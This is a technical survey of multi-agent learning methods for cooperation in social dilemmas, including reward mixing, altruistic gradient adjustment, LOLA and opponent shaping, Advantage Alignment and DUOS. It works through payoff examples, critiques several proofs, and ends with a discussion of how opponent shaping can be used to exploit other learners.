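Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, leaves the selfishness level unchanged. An incentive of fixed size, however, has to be reset when the payoffs are multiplied. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which agents reward each other with tokens of a set value. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, the token has to be worth at least 1. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten, it has to be worth at least 10, although the dilemma is the same. A mixing weight that works in the original game still works after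 this scaling, but it may not work if the proportions between payoffs change. If the multiplier in the public goods game drops from 1.5 to 1.2, the selfishness level rises from 0.5 to 2, and a weight chosen to match the old level is too small for the new game.

Xu and colleagues change what gets mixed. Each player maximizes the logarithm of its own payoff plus w times the logarithms of the others' payoffs, so a loss to a player who has little counts for more. This requires positive payoffs. Adding 1 to every entry of the prisoner's dilemma table gives 4, 1, 6 and 2, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium when w reaches

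(log 6 − log 4)/(log 4 − log 1) ≈ 0.29.

Without logarithms, the corresponding weight is 0.67. The apparent advantage of the lower threshold with logarithms depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 10 instead of 1 to every entry raises that threshold to 0.55.

### What a single prosocial agent can do

A designer often controls only one of the agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer study this case in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), using the mixture in the last row of the table. They call an agent with a positive w prosocial. In a Stag Hunt, two players choose between hunting a stag together and foraging alone. Hunting together gives the highest reward, hunting alone gives the lowest, and foraging is safe.

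If hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives −2, a selfish player hunts only if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability of at least 0.75. For a player with w = 0.5, who cares equally about both payoffs, the threshold is 0.375. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. They also prove that if just one player has a high enough w, learning from intermediate beliefs can lead only to joint hunting. In their simulations of two-player matrix games, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five players, the result depended on who played with whom. One prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network made a large difference, but in a game where the least diligent player determines everyone's payoff, even several sometimes did not help.

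This works because joint hunting is already an equilibrium. Once one player reliably hunts, its partner follows out of self-interest. In a social dilemma played once, the partner has no such reason to cooperate. If only player 1 in the public goods game is prosocial, it contributes its whole budget while player 2 contributes nothing, which raises the group's welfare but leaves player 1 worse off.

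### Learning the mixture

D3C, the method of Gemp and colleagues, lets agents find the weights while they learn. Each agent chooses how much of its own loss to keep and how to divide the rest among the others. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the total loss stays the same and no agent can create or destroy rewards. Each agent then trains on the sum of the share it kept and the shares it received. At the start, each agent keeps 99 per cent of its loss. If all agents eventually share equally, each one minimizes the group's average loss.

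To choose the shares, the agents try to lower the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. Computing it for a whole game is usually hopeless. Gemp and colleagues therefore consider only the short line from the agents' present parameters to the place where the next gradient step takes them. For a small enough step Δt, they prove that the price of anarchy along this line is at most the largest value, over all agents, of

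1 + Δt · max(0, d(log fᵢ)/dt + ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖²/(μfᵢ)),

up to errors of order Δt². Here fᵢ is agent i's mixed loss, ∇ᵢfᵢ is its gradient in agent i's own parameters and μ is a constant that the user sets. For training they simplify the expression and have each agent adjust its shares to reduce

max(0, dfᵢ/dt + ε),

with ε another constant. An agent whose loss is falling fast enough leaves its shares alone, and an agent whose loss is rising changes them. Gemp and colleagues recognize in this a version of win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that outperforms tit-for-tat in some studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

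In the public goods game, two plain gradient learners cut their contributions. With α = 0.1, this raises each one's loss by 0.0125 per step, so both start to give away shares. Once each has given away a share s, the slope of its loss in its own contribution is 0.25 − s, and its loss rises at a rate of 0.5(0.25 − s). With ε = 0, the pressure to share ends at s = 0.25, where the players neither cut nor raise their contributions. A positive ε carries them past that point. Because the rule responds to rising losses rather than high ones, two players who have contributed nothing from the start never share when ε = 0.

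Many reinforcement learning environments provide no formula for dfᵢ/dt. In these environments, an agent perturbs its shares at random, keeps the new shares for a while, and moves in the opposite direction if its loss has risen. The agents need to exchange only their rewards.

Gemp and colleagues tested the exact version on a road network with four drivers, where each driver is drawn to a new shortcut but commutes lengthen from 65 to 80 minutes when everyone takes it. Plain gradient learners all took the shortcut, while D3C brought commute times close to the best possible. In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, D3C reached the optimum over 1000 runs. The neural-network experiments used ten training runs per game. In the Coin Game, the agents approached the returns of fully cooperative agents, though in some runs they temporarily went back to defecting. In Cleanup, they earned more than agents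 without mixing and took turns cleaning.

These results are good for a method that doesn't need a reward written for each particular game, but its theoretical guarantees are weaker. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem in economics rules out a mechanism that is always efficient, balances its budget, attracts every participant and gives none a reason to deviate. Of these four properties, D3C guarantees only the balanced budget.

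### Altruistic gradient adjustment

Reward mixing combines payoffs before the agents differentiate. Altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA), the method of Li and colleagues, combines gradients and adds a term with second derivatives. Let ℓc be the group loss, ξc its gradient with respect to everyone's parameters, and Hc the matrix of its second derivatives. The update is

ξc + λ(ξ + Hcξc).

ξc serves the group and ξ serves each player's own interest. Hcξc is the gradient of ½‖ξc‖², so a step against it makes the group gradient shorter and leads towards a fixed point of the group loss.

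AgA uses SGA's terminology and sign rule, but it has no symplectic part. Hc contains the second derivatives of a single function, so its antisymmetric part is zero, and SGA applied to the group loss would be ordinary gradient descent. AgA's second-order term is the one from consensus optimization, computed for the group loss, and it does not counteract rotation that comes from ξ. In the game with losses xy and −xy, the group loss is zero everywhere, so AgA reduces to λξ, and for any positive λ the players spiral outwards as plain gradient learners do.

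Without the Hcξc term, AgA is reward mixing. Player i's part of ξc + λξ is the gradient of ℓc + λℓᵢ, which has the same direction as the gradient from Apt and Schäfer's formula with w = 1/λ. A larger λ therefore gives more weight to player i's own loss relative to the group's.

In the public goods game, with the contributions themselves as parameters, the group loss is linear and Hc is zero. Each player's part of the update is

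−0.5 + 0.25λ.

Players step against the update, so they contribute only if λ is below 2, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of w = 0.5. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 in this game and λ = 100 as the default in their larger ones. With λ = 100, players in the raw public goods game would contribute nothing. The comparison does not carry over directly to neural networks, where the group loss is a curved function of the parameters and Hcξc does not vanish.

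Li and colleagues also choose the sign of λ at each step. Writing h for Hcξc, they give λ the sign of

(ξc · h)(ξ · h + ‖h‖²).

The main theoretical result, Corollary 4.3, concerns the AgA update near fixed points of the group objective. The angle between the AgA update and h should be no larger than the angle between the group gradient ξc and h near a stable fixed point, and no smaller near an unstable one. AgA should therefore approach stable fixed points of the group loss more directly than the group gradient does, and leave unstable ones faster.

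### An example with an optimum inside the range

A small game allows a check of both the update and the corollary. The losses are

x²/2 + x for player 1 and y²/2 − x for player 2.

Player 1's loss is lowest at x = −1, but lowering x by one unit raises player 2's loss by one unit. The group loss is x²/2 + y²/2, which is lowest at (0, 0). Here ξ = (x + 1, y), ξc = (x, y), and Hc is the identity matrix, so h = (x, y) as well. All the rules below bring y to 0, but they differ in where they leave x.

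| Update | Player 1's part | Where x comes to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient learning, or SGA | x + 1 | −1 |
| Group gradient alone | x | 0 |
| AgA with λ = 1, without the second-order term | 2x + 1 | −1/2 |
| AgA with λ = 1 | 3x + 1 | −1/3 |

The second-order term moves x toward the group optimum, but not all the way. For any fixed positive λ, AgA stops at x = −λ/(1 + 2λ), which approaches −1/2 as λ grows.

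At the group optimum, ξc is zero, so Hcξc is zero too, leaving only λξ in the update. AgA with a fixed λ can therefore rest there only if no player's own gradient pulls it away. In a social dilemma, the players' own gradients usually do. For instance, adding −y to player 1's loss and y to player 2's turns the example into a true social dilemma, in which both players lose by acting selfishly. AgA with λ = 1 then stops at (−1/3, −1/3) instead of at the group optimum. This problem does not arise in the public goods game because its optimum lies at the edge of the permitted range, where the budget stops the players from going further.

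In the original example, the sign rule gives λ the sign of 2x² + x + 2y². On the line y = 0, this expression is negative between x = −1/2 and x = 0 and positive on either side. With λ = −1, player 1's part of the update is x − (2x + 1) = −(x + 1), so x rises. With λ = 1 and x above zero, it is 3x + 1, so x falls. Both updates move x towards 0, but neither approaches zero as x does. From x = −1 with α = 0.1, x first passes 0 on the twelfth step, then jumps back and forth between roughly −0.1 and 0.1 for as long as the step size stays the same.

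So the sign rule does take AgA near the group optimum. But while λ is negative, player 1's own gradient enters the update with a minus sign, and the method pushes player 1 to increase its own loss more strongly than the group gradient would. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' aim of respecting individual interests. The group gradient alone reaches the same point without the jumping.

### The gap in the corollary

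At (0.1, 0.1), close to the stable fixed point, the group gradient is (0.1, 0.1) and so is h. The angle between them is zero. Both factors in the sign rule are positive, so λ is positive, and with λ = 1 the AgA update is

(0.1, 0.1) + (1.1, 0.1) + (0.1, 0.1) = (1.3, 0.3).

This points about 32 degrees away from h, although by the corollary the angle should be no larger than zero. The angle grows closer to the fixed point, because ξc and h shrink with the distance while ξ stays close to (1, 0). At (0.01, 0.01) it is about 43 degrees.

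The mistake is in the proof in Appendix B of the paper. The proof follows the SGA papers in checking whether the squared cosine of the angle between the update and a target direction rises or falls as λ moves away from zero. The squared cosine is a fraction with the squared length of the update in its denominator, but Li and colleagues differentiate only the numerator. This would be harmless for SGA, because Aᵀξ is perpendicular to ξ and the squared length of the update has no term proportional to λ. AgA's adjustment is generally not perpendicular to ξc, so the squared length of its update does have such a term, which the proof omits.

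Writing v for ξ + h and differentiating the whole fraction gives a different rule. λ should have the sign of

(ξc · h)[‖ξc‖²(v · h) − (ξc · h)(ξc · v)],

and even then the result holds only when λ is small. In the example the bracket is zero everywhere. ξc already points along h, so no adjustment of either sign can improve the alignment.

AgA may still perform well in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments rather than the corollary. The only part of the theory that still holds is what AgA shares with reward mixing, which is that putting enough weight on the group gradient in the update can turn defection into cooperation.

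### Removing the conflict between gradients

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, criticize AgA for focusing on the stability of the collective objective without addressing open conflict between the two gradients. Their method, FCGrad, needs no second derivatives. It uses returns, which agents maximize, so they step along the gradients rather than against them.

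Each agent computes two gradients with respect to its own parameters. One, g_ind, belongs to its own expected return, and the other, g_col, to the average return of all agents. If the dot product of the two is zero or positive, the agent follows the weighted average (1 − β)g_ind + βg_col, with a β between 0 and 1 that the researcher sets for each game. If it is negative, one objective can only gain at the other's expense along these directions, and the agent compares the returns themselves:

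- If its own return is no higher than the average, it follows g_ind after removing the component that lies along g_col.
- If its own return is above the average, it follows g_col after removing the component that lies along g_ind.

For example, let g_ind = (1, 0) and g_col = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. An agent that earns less than the average moves along (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to g_col. A small step in this direction raises the agent's own return and leaves the average return roughly unchanged. An agent that earns more than the average moves along (0, 1), which raises the average and leaves its own return roughly unchanged.

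Kim and Sycara prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that a sufficiently small step lowers neither the agent's own return nor the average return. The proof treats both returns as functions of one agent's parameters, with the other agents' parameters held fixed. Kim and Sycara add that all agents' returns improve when all of them use the method. This is right to a first approximation for the average return, since no agent's step lowers it, but it does not follow for individual returns. Suppose player 2 controls a number z, player 1 receives −z and player 2 receives 3z. The average return is then z. Player 2's own return and the average both increase with z, so their gradients do not conflict. Player 2 therefore keeps raising z, and player 1's return keeps falling.

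According to the second theorem, the gap between an agent's own return and the average shrinks to zero. If that holds for every agent, all of them end with equal returns. Apart from conditions on smoothness and step size, the theorem assumes that the two gradients will eventually conflict again as long as a gap remains. In the game with z they never do, and the gap grows without limit. Kim and Sycara consider the assumption reasonable in mixed-motive games, especially near an equilibrium, but they acknowledge that it may fail in practice and that the choice of β can affect whether it holds.

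However, recurring conflict is not enough. In the public goods game, each player has g_ind = −0.25 and g_col = 0.25. The gradients conflict at every step, but because they are exactly opposite, removing the component of one along the other leaves nothing. Players who start with contributions of 0.8 and 0.6 stay there, with payoffs of 1.25 and 1.45, so each payoff remains 0.1 from the average. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that what is left of a gradient after the projection is at least half as long as the shorter of the two original gradients. This holds when the gradients are up to 150 degrees apart but can fail at larger angles, as it does here at 180 degrees.

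A neural network with many parameters does not necessarily help. If it outputs only one contribution, the individual and group gradients are both multiples of that contribution's gradient and still point in exactly opposite directions. FCGrad needs games in which an agent makes several decisions, as in Cleanup and Harvest, so that it can change some of them to its own benefit without harming the group. In the one-shot public goods game, FCGrad keeps contributions from falling but does not raise them. Equal returns would not prove that the players cooperate, since two players who contribute nothing also earn the same.

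## Anticipating how the other agents will learn

A player who gives weight to the group's welfare helps the others whether or not they return the help, so a selfish learner can exploit that player. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) want agents to learn reciprocity, which means cooperating if the others cooperate. They do not want agents to learn unconditional cooperation, because it is usually a dominated strategy.

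On the third view, self-interest is enough to produce reciprocity if agents take each other's learning into account. Plain gradient learners treat the other agents as fixed, but those agents are also learning, and what they learn depends on how they are treated. A player who returns cooperation and punishes defection makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner. A partner that follows its own gradient will then drift towards cooperating, which benefits the first player. The first player only needs an update that includes the effect of its behaviour on the partner's next update, not concern for the group. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is someone to cooperate with.

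### From one predicted step to LOLA

Foerster and colleagues turned this idea into a learning rule called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Let L₁ and L₂ be the two players' losses, θ₁ and θ₂ their parameters, and ∇₂L₁ the gradient of player 1's loss with respect to player 2's parameters. Player 1 predicts that player 2 will take one plain gradient step, −η∇₂L₂, where η is the predicted step size. It then tries to lower the loss it will have after that step:

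L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − η∇₂L₂) ≈ L₁ − η ∇₂L₁ · ∇₂L₂.

The approximation is good when η is small. Player 1 differentiates the right-hand side with respect to θ₁. Both gradients in the product depend on θ₁, so the product rule adds two corrections to the plain gradient:

∇₁L₁ − η(∇₂₁L₁)ᵀ∇₂L₂ − η(∇₂₁L₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁.

Here ∇₂₁L is the matrix that records how ∇₂L changes when θ₁ changes.

The first correction accounts for player 2's next step but treats that step as fixed. The method that uses only this correction was published by Zhang and Lesser in 2010, and Letcher and colleagues later named it LookAhead. The second correction, the shaping term, accounts for player 1's ability to change player 2's step. Foerster and colleagues kept only the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues restored the LookAhead correction because their stability proofs depend on it.

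For any number of players who share a step size α and also use it as the predicted step size, the full LOLA update is

ξ − αJₒξ − αχ,

where Jₒ is the game Jacobian with each player's own block set to zero. Player i's part of χ is

χᵢ = Σ (∇ⱼᵢLⱼ)ᵀ ∇ⱼLᵢ,

summed over all other players j.

The factor ∇ⱼLᵢ measures how player j's parameters affect player i's loss. In the public goods game it is −0.75, a benefit to player i. SGA never uses this factor because it appears in neither ξ nor J, but it enters χ whenever player i can influence player j's gradient.

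In a two-player zero-sum game, this extra information is redundant because ∇₂L₁ = −∇₂L₂. The minus signs cancel to give χ = Jₒξ, so the shaping term repeats the LookAhead correction. In the game with losses xy and −xy, Jₒ is the antisymmetric part A, and the LOLA update becomes ξ + 2αAᵀξ, which is SGA with λ = 2α. Shaping can therefore damp rotation as well. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA learners with exact gradients ended at the equilibrium 98.8 per cent of the time, while plain gradient learners never did. LOLA and SGA differ when the players' interests partly agree.

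### When shaping produces cooperation

Shaping has no effect in the one-shot public goods game. Each player's slope is 0.25 whatever the other contributes, so neither can influence the other's next step and χ is zero. Two LOLA learners therefore stop contributing, just as plain gradient learners do. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, shaping strengthens the push to defect. Player 2 gains two points by defecting against a cooperator but only one by defecting against a defector, so player 1 can weaken player 2's incentive to defect by defecting.

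Shaping needs a game in which players can respond to each other. Suppose that player 2 contributes an amount a to the public pot, and that in the next round player 1 contributes a fraction r of that amount. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Compared with keeping their budgets,

player 1 gains 0.75a − 0.25ra, and player 2 gains 0.75ra − 0.25a.

Player 2 benefits from contributing if r is above one third. Player 1's payoff has slope −0.25a in r, so a plain gradient learner in that role matches less and less, and player 2 ends up contributing nothing.

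Now let player 1 use LOLA while player 2 remains a plain gradient learner. Since these are gains, the players step along the slopes. Player 1's slope in r has three parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.25a |
| LookAhead correction | −0.25η(0.75r − 0.25) |
| Shaping term | 0.75η(0.75 − 0.25r) |

Increasing r raises player 2's slope by 0.75 per unit, and the shaping term multiplies that 0.75 by what player 2's contribution is worth to player 1. With η = 1, the three parts add up to 0.625 − 0.375r − 0.25a, which is positive unless r and a are both 1. Player 1 therefore matches more and more, player 2 starts to contribute, and both end up gaining 0.5. With the LookAhead correction alone, player 2 still ends up contributing nothing.

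Player 1 cares only about its own payoff throughout, which is the best argument for the third view. Results from the repeated prisoner's dilemma support it. There, two LOLA learners with exact gradients mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1 for permanent cooperation and −1.98 for plain gradient learners. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when each learner had to infer the other's parameters from its behaviour.

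### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues found a simple game in which shaping makes both players worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push their pedals with forces x and y. Their losses are

(x + y)² − 2x for player 1 and (x + y)² − 2y for player 2.

The squared term penalizes the agents for working against each other, which they avoid when y is close to −x. The linear terms reward each agent for pedalling forwards.

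Write s for x + y. Both parts of ξ equal 2(s − 1), so plain gradient learning stops wherever s = 1. Both parts of Jₒξ are 4(s − 1). For the shaping term, player 1's force raises player 2's slope by 2 per unit, and player 2's force raises player 1's loss at a rate of 2s, so both parts of χ are 4s. Each player's LOLA update is therefore

2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs = 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)].

This is zero where

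x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

LOLA changes where the two riders' learning settles. Each rider predicts that pushing harder will make the other ease off, so both push harder and neither eases off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

Both players always change their force by the same amount, so x − y keeps its starting value, and each player's loss is s² − s plus a constant. At s = 1, s² − s is zero, leaving only the constant.

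| Step size α | Where x + y settles under LOLA | Extra loss for each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.125 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 |

Letcher and colleagues state that the new resting value exceeds 1 for every positive α. This is true only when α is below 1/4, but LOLA converges only in that range, so they are still right that both players lose wherever LOLA settles. Smaller steps reduce the losses but slow learning.

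The original resting points, at s = 1, are not good for the pair either, because total loss is lowest at s = 1/2, where each player would be 0.25 better off. The tandem game is a mild social dilemma, and LOLA leaves the players further from the best outcome than plain gradient learning does.

### Stable opponent shaping

The LookAhead update, ξ − αJₒξ, is zero wherever ξ is zero. Letcher and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable fixed point from any start close enough to it, in every differentiable game, if the step size is small enough. But LookAhead learners mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) therefore keeps the shaping term but scales it by a number p between 0 and 1:

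ξ − αJₒξ − pαχ.

At each step, SOS computes two upper limits for p and uses the smaller. Write ξ₀ for the LookAhead update.

The first limit prevents the shaping term from cancelling ξ₀. If −αχ points at least partly in the direction of ξ₀, the limit is 1. Otherwise, it is the smaller of 1 and

a‖ξ₀‖² / (αχ · ξ₀),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1 that the user sets. The dot product of the SOS update with ξ₀ is then at least (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖², so the update can vanish only where ξ₀ does.

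The second limit makes shaping fade near a fixed point. It equals ‖ξ‖² when ‖ξ‖ is below another constant b, and 1 otherwise.

In the tandem game with α = 0.1, LOLA stops at s = 4/3 because both components of ξ₀ and both components of αχ are 0.53, so they cancel. With a = b = 0.5, the first limit on the shaping term is 0.5 and the second is 1. SOS uses the smaller of the two and halves the term, which leaves each player an update of 0.27, and both pedal less hard. Over 300 runs, the average loss was 0 for SOS learners and 4/9 for LOLA learners.

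Letcher and colleagues prove three results about SOS for small step sizes:

- From a nearby start, it converges to stable fixed points.
- If it converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the original game.
- Close to a strict saddle, the starting points that lead to the saddle have zero volume.

The first result does not apply to the tandem game because all four entries of J are 2, so J is not invertible. Letcher and colleagues still call the game's fixed points stable. The evidence that SOS settles at s = 1 comes from the experiment.

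The second result implies that SOS, like SGA, cannot create a better fixed point, so it will never settle at s = 1/2 in the tandem game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation through tit-for-tat is already available, SOS agents mostly found it, while SGA agents mostly defected.

Shaping does not always lead to the better of two equilibria. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* that LOLA and SOS learners in a Stag Hunt tend to settle at an equilibrium where each gets 1, although another gives each 4. To address this, they borrow from the group-welfare methods and have each agent apply SOS to its own loss plus c times the other's, learning c along the way. Since a hostile partner could exploit unconditional goodwill, each agent accounts for how changes in its own c affect the other's.

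### Two repairs to the prediction

LOLA models the other player as a plain gradient learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) trained neural networks to produce pairs of updates that predict each other correctly. These updates converged over a wider range of predicted step sizes than LOLA's, but the paper proves that even correct mutual prediction does not preserve stable fixed points.

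LOLA's results also depend on how a strategy is encoded in parameters, and agents that use neural networks often end up defecting permanently. Zhao and colleagues address this with proximal LOLA (POLA), which penalizes changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. Agents trained with POLA learned reciprocity more reliably.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA and its immediate successors need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation and are noisy in large games. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that shapes other agents' learning using only first derivatives. The method uses the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. A player's advantage at step t, written A¹ₜ for player 1, is the total reward it expects once both players have acted minus the total it expected just before. A positive advantage means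 the step went better than expected. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

The derivation assumes that player 2 tries to maximize its own return and chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it expects from the action and β is a positive constant. Player 1's strategy affects these expected returns, so it also affects what player 2 will do. Duque and colleagues differentiate through this dependence, drop a normalizing factor, and estimate the rest from sampled play. The outcome is ordinary policy-gradient learning with a modified advantage:

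A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ,

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over all earlier steps k < t.

The sum measures how well the game has gone for player 1 so far. Suppose that βγ = 0.5 and player 1 can do a favour whose advantage is −1 for itself and 3 for player 2. If the sum is 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and player 1 learns to do the favour. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −4, and player 1 learns to withhold it, so the formula produces reciprocity. Like χ, the added term multiplies player 2's effect on player 1 by player 1's effect on player 2. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term can be written as a sum of such products under certain conditions.

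*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also states a theorem that Advantage Alignment leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged, because the added term is zero there. This is true when equilibrium play involves no randomness, since all advantages are then zero, but it can fail when the players randomize. In Chicken, two players drive towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. In one equilibrium of the repeated game, both players swerve with probability one half in every round and average 2. After a round in which player 2 swerved, player 1 has just received 3 or 4, which is above its average of 2, so its past advantage is positive. Player 2 can now expect 3.5 if player 1 swerves and 0.5 if it does not. The added term therefore makes player 1 swerve more often after player 2 has swerved, and less often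 after player 2 has gone straight. This moves the players away from the equilibrium and towards reciprocity.

Advantage Alignment learned a strategy resembling tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a bargaining game, agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and did not give in to an opponent that always defected. The largest test was a seven-player version of Harvest in which five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. The best of ten trained agents scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, while the best rival method scored 0.94.

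A follow-up paper suggests that this success is not due to shaping alone. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, use the version of the formula for more than two players, which sums the added term over all the others. They point out that an agent's estimates of its future reward lag behind while it improves, so steps keep turning out better than expected and past advantages are positive on average. If b is the average of the sum in brackets, the formula then contains

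A¹ₜ + βγb × (the sum of the other players' advantages).

When βγb = 1, this is exactly the advantage of an agent trained on everyone's summed rewards. Early in training, Advantage Alignment therefore resembles a group-welfare method, and this bias fades as the estimates improve. The paper suggests that the bias keeps agents from falling into defection at the start.

Advantage Alignment is not equivalent to training agents on summed rewards. The same paper tests both approaches in a simulated economy where companies can spend money to reduce climate risk. Agents trained on summed rewards with a standard algorithm failed to find the best policies once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high with up to ten agents. The authors suspect that summing rewards makes it harder for an agent to tell which part of the total it caused.

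### An update rule found by search

All these rules were derived by hand, and they require information about the other player that an agent may not have, such as its parameters, strategy or rewards. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), which finds the rule by training.

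DUOS uses two neural networks. A small one plays the game and starts each "lifetime" with a random strategy. The second network holds the learning rule and changes that strategy after every match of 20 rounds. For each situation that a memory-one strategy distinguishes, the rule takes as input how often the situation arose, how often the opponent then cooperated, the agent's probability of cooperating, and the agent's average reward. It also receives the agent's payoff table. It outputs a change in the agent's tendency to cooperate in each situation. After training, the rule stays fixed and never receives the opponent's strategy, parameters, learning rule or payoffs.

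The researchers train the rule to maximize the agent's return over lifetimes of 100 matches. They add random noise to the rule's outputs, play four lifetimes from the same starting strategies, and reinforce the changes that led to better results than in the other three lifetimes. This avoids having to differentiate through the opponent's learning. In the first stage, copies of DUOS and plain gradient learners each account for 40 per cent of the training, and opponents who nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect account for 10 per cent each. In six further rounds, the researchers train new opponents to beat the current rule and add them to the mix.

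They then held a tournament in five games. The entrants included plain gradient learners and versions of LOLA and POLA that infer the opponent's strategy from its actions. M-FOS and SHAPER, whose networks learn in advance how to steer a learning opponent, also competed, as did Reciprocator, which ties an agent's reward to the opponent's returns. Scores are average rewards per round, or per step in the Coin Game, and exclude matches between copies of the same method.

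| Game | DUOS's rank | DUOS's score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 1st of 9 | 2.18 | 2.18 (DUOS) |
| Repeated matching pennies | 2nd of 7 | 0.07 | 0.12 (SHAPER) |
| Chicken | 3rd of 7 | 1.52 | 1.56 (Reciprocator) |
| Stag Hunt | 5th of 7 | 3.42 | 3.67 (M-FOS) |
| Coin Game | 3rd of 5 | 0.05 | 0.33 (SHAPER) |

When the researchers rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, DUOS had the highest average (0.815), ahead of SHAPER (0.713), M-FOS (0.614) and the plain gradient learner (0.391). Only these four played all five games. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma without further training, so part of what it learned carries over to other games.

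Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of the tournament because they could not reproduce its prisoner's dilemma result in any of six attempts. They had to rebuild the experiment because its code had not been released. The tournament therefore does not show whether DUOS is better than Advantage Alignment, and the failed attempts are a reason to be cautious about the older method's results.

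DUOS has not yet learned to shape in a larger game. The Coin Game has too many situations to adjust one by one, so there the rule can only shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step. It learned to leave the step almost unchanged, so its third place came from ordinary learning.

### Shaping as exploitation

The main objection to opponent shaping is that an agent able to steer a learner towards cooperation can also steer it into a bad deal. In the matching example, if η is lowered from 1 to 0.6, player 1 settles on matching only 56 per cent of what player 2 contributes. Player 1 then gains 0.61 and player 2 gains 0.17, though player 2 still does better than if nobody had contributed. Similarly, when Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with a plain gradient learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the plain learner averaged −1.54, which was worse than the LOLA learner's −1.28 but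 better than the −1.99 averaged by two plain learners.

When DUOS played a plain gradient learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players at first cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the plain learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS received an average payoff of 3.96 per round and the plain learner 0.90, less than the 1 it would have received if both had always defected. The pair's total was 4.86 per round, compared with 2 under mutual defection, so the result looks like a success when measured by total welfare.

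DUOS achieves this by changing its strategy over time. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS at its final strategy and replayed the lifetimes, the plain learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds in the last match. A player that only looks for the best response to its partner's current behaviour can be led step by step into a position it would not have reached against a fixed opponent.

Defenders of shaping can reply that its victims can start shaping too. In the experiments of Foerster and colleagues, a plain learner facing a LOLA learner could raise its average payoff from −1.54 to −1.04 by switching to LOLA, and its partner gained too. The tournament offers some support, since the LOLA entrant averaged 2.76 against DUOS and DUOS averaged 2.58, both fairly close to the 3 of full cooperation.

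This reply raises the worry of an arms race in which each side tries to predict the other's predictions. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order LOLA learner, which predicts that its opponent uses LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA learner it averaged −1.17 and its opponent −1.14, so both did worse than two ordinary LOLA learners. Foerster and colleagues still expected that an adversary with a more powerful search could exploit LOLA. In the 2026 tournament, M-FOS averaged 1.66 against the LOLA entrant, which averaged 1.53. LOLA avoided heavy losses, but the two hardly cooperated.

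A stronger reply is that shaping agents can learn to cooperate with each other if that is part of their training. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds, and pairs from separate training runs behaved similarly. Training partners seem to matter more than the algorithm. The tournament version of M-FOS was among the worst at cooperating with its own copies in the prisoner's dilemma, but a version trained increasingly against other M-FOS learners cooperated almost fully from the first match.

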